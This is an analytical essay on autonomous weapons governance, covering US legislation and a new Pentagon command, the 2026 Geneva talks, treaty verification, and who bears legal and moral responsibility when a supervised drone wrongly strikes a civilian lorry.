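The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something of this kind in June, in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive, which requires the department to build weapons that allow for judgement. Only the committee's wording clearly covers a force that has a well-designed weapon but gives its officers no time to think.

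The draft also requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control if something fails. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. An autonomous weapon that works without a radio link would have trouble meeting these requirements, so the draft may be stricter in practice than its familiar central phrase suggests.

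NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. The features it lists are mostly properties of the machine, and an officer with 20 seconds per case could have all of them and still catch few errors. The draft bill sets no minimum review time and doesn't require anyone to measure how many planted errors a reviewer catches.

Its planned incident repository could eventually help with that. The department would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because accidents are rare. To calculate an error rate, the department would also need to record how often each system was used. Another provision would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

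It is not clear whether the human-judgement provisions remained in the bill after the two chambers negotiated. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December. That text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. The Senate committee's June wording is not law, and anyone relying on it would need to check it against the final text.

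### Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon began to build an organisation that would field far more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

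The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to name its first commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial working capability by 1 October. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The Arms Control Association says the Senate draft requires a similar command for robotics, while the Senate Armed Services Committee says in its own summary that the bill permits one.

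The approved mission is mostly about supply. The command must work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and must win "the cost exchange". This means spending less on an attack or defence than the enemy has to spend in return. The mission statement doesn't give the command power to decide how autonomous a weapon may be.

It could still affect the answer. Under the current directive, combatant commanders need senior approval to use or modify an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, and the new commander presumably would too. That commander would also be under pressure to adapt drones quickly. If engineers update a drone's targeting software every two weeks, someone has to judge each time whether the change is "substantial" enough to require a new review, and a commander whose success depends on speed has a reason to decide that it isn't.

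### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for human involvement appropriate to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Either live supervision or limits set beforehand can meet this standard. Like the US directive, the policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons may be less strict than it first appears. In a 2022 paper for the UN expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, have no human control at any stage of the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, an off switch is enough to exempt it. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five, so China could support such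 a ban while giving up little military capability.

Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, Russia also cited its 2024 working paper at the November conference in Geneva, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel has also told the UN talks that existing law is adequate, and that human judgement applies throughout a weapon's life. On Israel's view, an engineer's choice during design could count towards the human judgement behind a strike years later.

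These positions do not reliably indicate what each force does. Just Security relays a Ukrainian intelligence account of the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its account needs independent support, but Russia's stated position would not forbid such a drone.

### Geneva, November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Before its review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist.

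The convention decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Jurist reports that opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia also raised procedural objections.

On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its form. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

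Reactions to the outcome differed mainly because people compared it with different things. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026, and the conference did not produce one. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

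The word "elaborate" has some value because it allows the experts to write actual rules. But supporters of a treaty will need consensus again to adopt one, so the states that blocked a mandate in 2026 can also block a protocol in 2028. Leaving the legal form open also affects the drafting. A state that expects a voluntary text may accept strong wording and then refuse to make it binding, while one that fears a treaty may try to weaken every clause.

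### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

The expert group's draft has two tiers. In versions from 2025, the first tier prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because their effects are indiscriminate by nature or because people can't exercise enough judgement and control over them. The second tier allows other autonomous weapons if states limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of the operation, and train the people who use the weapons.

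Suppose two hypothetical drones are sent to look for launchers in the valley. The first keeps changing its own definition of a launcher after take-off, and its commander can't predict what it will attack. This drone would probably fall under the ban. The second uses a fixed definition, searches 4 km of road for two hours, may attack only once, and has an operator who can call it off. It could be lawful under the second tier, provided its users had good reason to expect no timber lorries on that road.

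The US directive already has rules on time, area and operator intentions that resemble the second tier. This suggests that governments disagree less about what a responsible force should do than about whether a treaty should require it.

The first tier, a ban on weapons that can't comply with existing law, would add little to that law. It would still be useful if it settled disputed questions, such as how much a commander must be able to predict. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to apply, because a weapon's target list would often be enough to tell whether it broke the rule.

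### Definition

Opponents of a treaty can point out that states don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Just Security describes this as a major reason for the slow progress in Geneva. A broad definition would cover air defences that ships have used for decades, while a narrow one would let a state avoid the treaty by adding a button that the operator never has time to press.

The two-tier approach partly addresses this problem, because a broad definition does less harm when most of the weapons it covers are restricted rather than banned. National policy also contains vague terms. The Pentagon has fielded weapons under its directive without settling whether a scattered tank formation is still one "specific target group". Vague terms are a stronger reason to draft a treaty carefully than to have none, unless states would sign the same words while planning to interpret them in opposite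 ways.

### Verification and military competition

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's autonomy may depend on a software setting. A force could show inspectors a drone set to require an operator's approval before it strikes, then change the setting the next day.

If every weapon kept a protected log of why it chose a target, as the Senate draft proposes for US systems, investigators could reconstruct a disputed strike. To get the log, they would need the attacker's cooperation or a recovered drone, and an attacker with something to hide could withhold or alter the log. Treaty rules about physical features, such as a working radio link, would be easier to check, but checking them would reveal less about how a force uses the weapon.

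Poor verification matters more when breaking the rules brings a military advantage. Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval of strikes, and that the outcomes have these invented values:

| | B keeps approval | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops it | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

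Whatever B does, A gains by dropping approval, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 2, although they could have had 3. A treaty might keep them at 3 if each would respond to a detected breach by dropping approval too. If *q* is the probability that B detects a secret breach, A can expect

4 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q* = 4 − 2*q*

from cheating. This is less than 3 only when *q* is above one half. Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating, but with these numbers it has to succeed more often than not, and for a hidden software setting that is a lot to ask.

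The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for dropping human approval while the rival keeps it. If a force without human approval also shoots down its own aircraft and wastes missiles on lorries, that payoff may be only 2.5. Each state would then prefer to keep approval as long as the other did, and a treaty would mainly serve to reassure each that the other was keeping it. Horowitz's confidence that militaries will insist on reliable weapons fits this version better.

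But a military cares most about reliability where its own people and missions are at risk. The values in the table don't account for civilians in the target area, who suffer much of the harm from a wrong strike. A military could consider a weapon reliable if it rarely hits friendly troops but often hits farmers, and the farmers have no say in that country's policy. This is a good reason for outside rules even if competition turns out to be mild.

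Governments can change national policy faster than they can amend a treaty. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months, and the White House wants the US directive reviewed every year. A treaty that needs consensus for every amendment can't be revised that often, so it would have to set lasting limits and leave the technical details to national rules.

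A national policy also binds only the country that adopts it. The June memorandum says US competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If so, a better US directive can't correct that, but a treaty might if those competitors joined and complied.

The states building most of the autonomous weapons may not join a treaty that limits them. Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of that ban. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could restrain its members and perhaps make it harder for their companies to supply parts to others. It would not directly bind the main weapon-building states if they stayed out, so supporters have to decide whether to accept a weaker text to include them.

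## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Rules on weapons have little force unless someone answers for breaking them. Suppose the headquarters in the valley example switches its software to a supervised mode. The software labels vehicles, assigns an armed drone to any it labels hostile, and starts a 30-second countdown. The drone strikes unless the duty officer vetoes the attack.

At two in the morning, two alerts appear at once, and the officer needs 20 seconds to examine each. The first vehicle is a real launcher. The officer opens the second picture with 10 seconds left, sees logs on the trailer, and presses the veto two seconds too late. The drone destroys a timber lorry, killing the driver and a passenger.

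A colonel had ordered the supervised mode for that night. A private company had trained the classifier, and a defence ministry official had approved the system for service after tests in open desert. Each of them might be liable in a different way:

| Form of liability | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|
| War crime | An unlawful attack, and intent or knowledge (under some rules, recklessness) |
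| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| Negligence under national or military law | A duty of care and a failure to meet it |
| Maker's liability | A defect or carelessness that caused the harm |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by someone whose conduct counts as the state's |

### The officer

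It is unclear whether the officer carried out an attack. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), lawyers disagree about whether failing to stop an unlawful attack amounts to committing one. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. But the states that negotiated the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out.

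The officer's state of mind is a bigger obstacle to conviction. Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if the attacker acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary interprets this as including recklessness (recognising a risk and taking it anyway) but not ordinary negligence. The *Rome Statute* requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) also questions whether recklessness is enough under customary law, because the claim that it is relies mainly on decisions of international tribunals, although states have the main responsibility for trying wartime offences.

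The officer in the example tried to stop the strike, so the officer's conduct meets no version of the test. If the officer had seen the logs in time and let the drone continue in case the lorry was a launcher after all, that could have been reckless. If the officer had been asleep, that would have been negligence, which is not a war crime under either treaty. Some states punish negligence under their own criminal law, and others leave it to military discipline.

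Even negligence would be hard to prove here, because examining both alerts took 40 seconds and the officer had only 30. Bo and colleagues point out that automation bias and confusing displays can also keep a user from noticing a risk, which makes carelessness harder to prove.

### The colonel

The colonel has a better claim to be the attacker, especially on the ICRC's view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it. But the colonel wanted to hit launchers. Suppose tests had shown that 2 per cent of the software's targets were wrong, and the colonel expected 200 strikes. The chance of at least one wrong strike was

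1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent.

The colonel therefore knew that a wrong strike would almost certainly occur in the ordinary course of events. Treating that knowledge as intent, though it seems to fit the definition, would make a criminal of nearly every commander who runs a long bombing campaign. A court would more likely ask what the colonel knew about this particular strike, which, on those figures, had a 98 per cent chance of hitting a real launcher. The case against the colonel is stronger if he or she knew that nobody had tested the classifier on forest roads, because the colonel then had little reason to rely on the 2 per cent figure.

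Command responsibility does not apply here, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and the officer committed none. Where it does apply, the commander need not have intended the crime. Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, a military commander can be guilty if he or she "should have known" that forces under his or her control were committing crimes and failed to take the necessary measures.

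Some scholars would apply command responsibility by treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. Bo and colleagues set out the objection that a weapon cannot have the state of mind a crime requires, and that it is unclear how anyone could punish it. The objection is convincing. Command responsibility would apply if duty officers had knowingly let strikes on civilian lorries go ahead for weeks and the colonel had ignored the reports, but it does not make a software error a crime.

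### The company and the official

The lorry driver's family might sue the company. They would normally have to prove that the product had a defect, or that the company was careless in designing it or failed to warn of a known danger. If the company knew that its classifier failed on forest roads and didn't tell the army, the family would have a good argument. If the company did warn the army, much of the responsibility moves to whoever used the system on those roads anyway.

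US law often blocks such claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of that the government did not. This defence may fit a learned classifier badly, because an army can specify how accurate the program must be but not which patterns it learns. US law can also bar claims arising from combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 against the US government and companies that helped build the combat system on the Vincennes.

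An engineer, and similarly the official who approved fielding the weapon, could in principle be guilty of helping to commit a war crime, but normally only if a war crime was committed. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a legal scholar who argues that people who review weapons could be criminally responsible for seriously violating the duty to determine whether a new weapon is lawful. Such a case would be novel, and Bo found that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

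The official is more likely to face discipline, if anything. Approving the system after desert tests might be reasonable if the approval covered only deserts, but it would be much harder to defend approving it for use anywhere after reading a report that it failed among trees.

### The state

The law of state responsibility fits this case best because it doesn't require any one person to have a guilty mind. The officer, the colonel and the official all act for the state, so their conduct counts as the state's. According to Bo and colleagues, a private company's conduct counts only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts it as its own. But a state that fails to review the company's weapon properly breaches its own duty.

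The family's government would still have to show a breach. A strike on civilians may be lawful if the attackers took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Here, the attacking state tested the classifier in the wrong terrain and gave one officer 30 seconds to do 40 seconds of work. Both facts suggest that it did not do everything feasible to verify the target, even if no individual committed a crime.

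The rule is hard to enforce. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and national courts often refuse to judge a foreign state's military acts. Iran brought a case over Flight 655 to the International Court of Justice. In 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown, the United States settled without admitting liability and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

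### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the wording of treaties. A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea with an argument about machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose to act differently.
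2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect. The operator therefore answers for normal use, and the maker answers if the machine departs from the manual.
3. A machine that learns while in use can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict.
4. For some of its behaviour, therefore, neither of them can fairly be held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. He thinks society can't do without learning machines and so has to find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

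Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a similar idea to argue against certain weapons. In the main example, an intelligent aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The argument runs:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. The enemy is owed at least that much respect.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine made choices that they could neither control nor predict.
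3. The commander isn't responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because it cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow recognises that armies could decide to blame the commander, but thinks this would be unfair to someone who did not control the outcome. The argument is about future machines that act for reasons of their own. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the person who orders the shot accepts the risk that the shell will land in the wrong place.

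### Which premises survive

The most effective reply is that the colonel controlled whether to use the drone, even without controlling where it struck. A person who fires a gun into a crowd with their eyes shut is not excused by being unable to predict who would be hit. Choosing to deploy a weapon that nobody can predict is likewise often culpable.

Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions of their own without being fully responsible for them. The comparison illustrates the gap in responsibility, but it also suggests a way to close part of it. Recruiting children under fifteen is a war crime, and in its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found a Congolese militia leader guilty of recruiting and using them. The prosecutors didn't have to decide who was responsible for each killing by a child. A state could likewise make it an offence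 to field a weapon without adequate tests, whatever the weapon later does.

This reply doesn't cover every case. If the tests were thorough and the weapon still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the decision to use it was not culpable. In other cases, the colonel may be guilty only of taking an unjustified risk, which is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing a lorry driver.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a general, could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. This partly answers the objection about unfairness, since a general who volunteered has little reason to complain later. It could justify making the general resign, explain the strike publicly and apologise. But accepting responsibility doesn't mean the general had a criminal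 intention, so the promise can't support a conviction for a war crime. The promise's value also depends on the general still being in office when something goes wrong.

Several people can also share responsibility. In the lorry case, the company may have given a poor warning, the official approved the system too broadly, and the colonel gave one officer too much work. Each could answer for their own part, but sharing responsibility can make each part look too small to matter. Bo quotes a study of mistakes in war that describes how, after civilians die, the analyst can blame the commander's demands, the commander can blame poor intelligence, and nobody feels at fault.

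The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a different objection, to which Bo replies. War already produces many deaths for which nobody is criminally liable, for example when a reliable missile malfunctions or a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller therefore thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one.

In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict. The US military disciplined 16 people but did not treat the violations as war crimes because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

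Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. Bo also doubts that anyone can measure whether machines widen it, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors and most systems combine people and software. Heller's point weakens the case for singling out autonomous weapons, but it is a poor defence of the present situation. Even a machine that errs less often could cause more deaths that no one answers for if it makes many more strikes possible.

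These replies don't refute the premise that responsibility requires some control, or the claim that a machine can't answer for a death. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects the arguments against autonomous weapons as incoherent. That seems too strong, since something can make decisions without being fully responsible for them, as children do.

The premise that nobody has enough control fails, because an army can decide where to use a weapon, how long the countdown lasts and whether the program may keep learning. Matthias's claim that society can't do without learning machines is also doubtful for weapons. Some states told Bo and colleagues that they would never deploy an autonomous weapon that keeps learning after launch.

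With today's weapons, most of the gap in responsibility exists because states define war crimes narrowly, and they could reduce it by changing the law. Some failures would still occur despite proper care and without anyone being able to foresee them, and these are accidents in the ordinary sense. Someone still owes the victims' families an explanation, and the state can give one even when no individual deserves blame.

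### Blame for the nearest operator

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator has limited control over the system but takes most of the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it restarted when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. Some mentioned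 only further down that Airbus already knew of a problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them.

The test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is closer to the lorry case, because a safety driver was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. It also disabled the car's original automatic braking while it was running, and that braking would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

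This doesn't happen after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish also stresses that the argument is about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not how courts assign liability.

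A veto makes this kind of blame more likely, because there is always someone who could have pressed the button. The headline after the lorry strike might well be that an officer failed to stop it. A fair investigator would ask whether a competent officer could have stopped it with the same screen, workload and time. Here the answer is no, unless the officer happened to open the lorry's picture first. But operators can also be at fault. An officer who ignored a single alert for 30 seconds would deserve some of the blame. Although the Gettysburg's equipment was faulty, investigators had good grounds to criticise the decision made aboard the ship to fire.

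### Logs, named owners and payments

To ask that question, investigators need a record of what the officer could see and when. For the lorry, a useful log might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | Both alerts appear, each with a 30-second countdown |
| 02:14:20 | Officer finishes the first alert and opens the lorry's picture |
| 02:14:30 | Last moment at which the drone can turn away |
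| 02:14:32 | Officer presses the veto |

The log shows that the officer was working the whole time, whereas one that recorded only the countdown and the late veto would make the officer look slow. This log should also contain the picture, the classifier's score and the software version, since an engineer may replace that version within weeks.

Bo and colleagues think logs could help trace a violation to the people behind it, but caution that their practical effect is not well understood. A log may record that the software gave the lorry a score of 0.94 but not why. The unit that made the strike shouldn't hold the only copy of the log.

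Investigators also need to know who made each decision. A 2026 article in The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, describes a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI. The article found no published Australian standard for making that decision. As a stopgap, it suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval, and a review afterwards would record what the commander relied on.

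This would show who approved the strike and might prompt a useful question about the data. But if the commander has no time to check anything, the procedure mostly produces better evidence against the commander. An army should therefore also name the people who chose the countdown, the classifier's threshold and the number of alerts per officer. In the lorry case, those choices mattered more than anything the officer did.

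Similarly, the official who approves a system can sign a statement of the conditions the tests covered. If the approval reads "open desert only", a colonel who uses the system on a forest road has knowingly gone beyond it. Bo and colleagues note that departing from the limits set in a legal review can help prove intent or knowledge. The statement would have to expire when the software changes, and The Cove proposes a fresh legal review at that point. An official who signs without reading the test results should face a penalty, or the signature will soon become a formality.

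Publishing investigations lets outsiders check whether the blame went to the right place. Without the published reports on the Gettysburg and the Tornado, outsiders would know much less about the equipment faults behind both accidents. But the victims in those accidents were the armed forces' own aircrew, and a lorry driver's family has much less influence. The second US review of the Barisha strike is still secret. Armed forces can legitimately remove details that would help an enemy, but they can usually publish how long an officer had to decide and whether anyone had tested the software in that terrain.

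A family can receive compensation sooner than a court can reach a verdict. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict that involve autonomous weapons, even when no individual has committed a crime. A state could go further and compensate every civilian harmed by mistake, without requiring proof of fault. The family wouldn't need to find out why the classifier failed or which of five people was careless. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

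Such payments would also give the state a reason to prevent mistakes, though a weak one if the sums are small compared with the cost of the weapons. They shouldn't replace an investigation, because a state might then treat them as a fee for carrying on as before. The family would still have to show that the strike killed the driver and that the driver was a civilian. The second point could be the hardest to prove if the army's only record of the lorry is the label "launcher", so someone other than the army should decide it.
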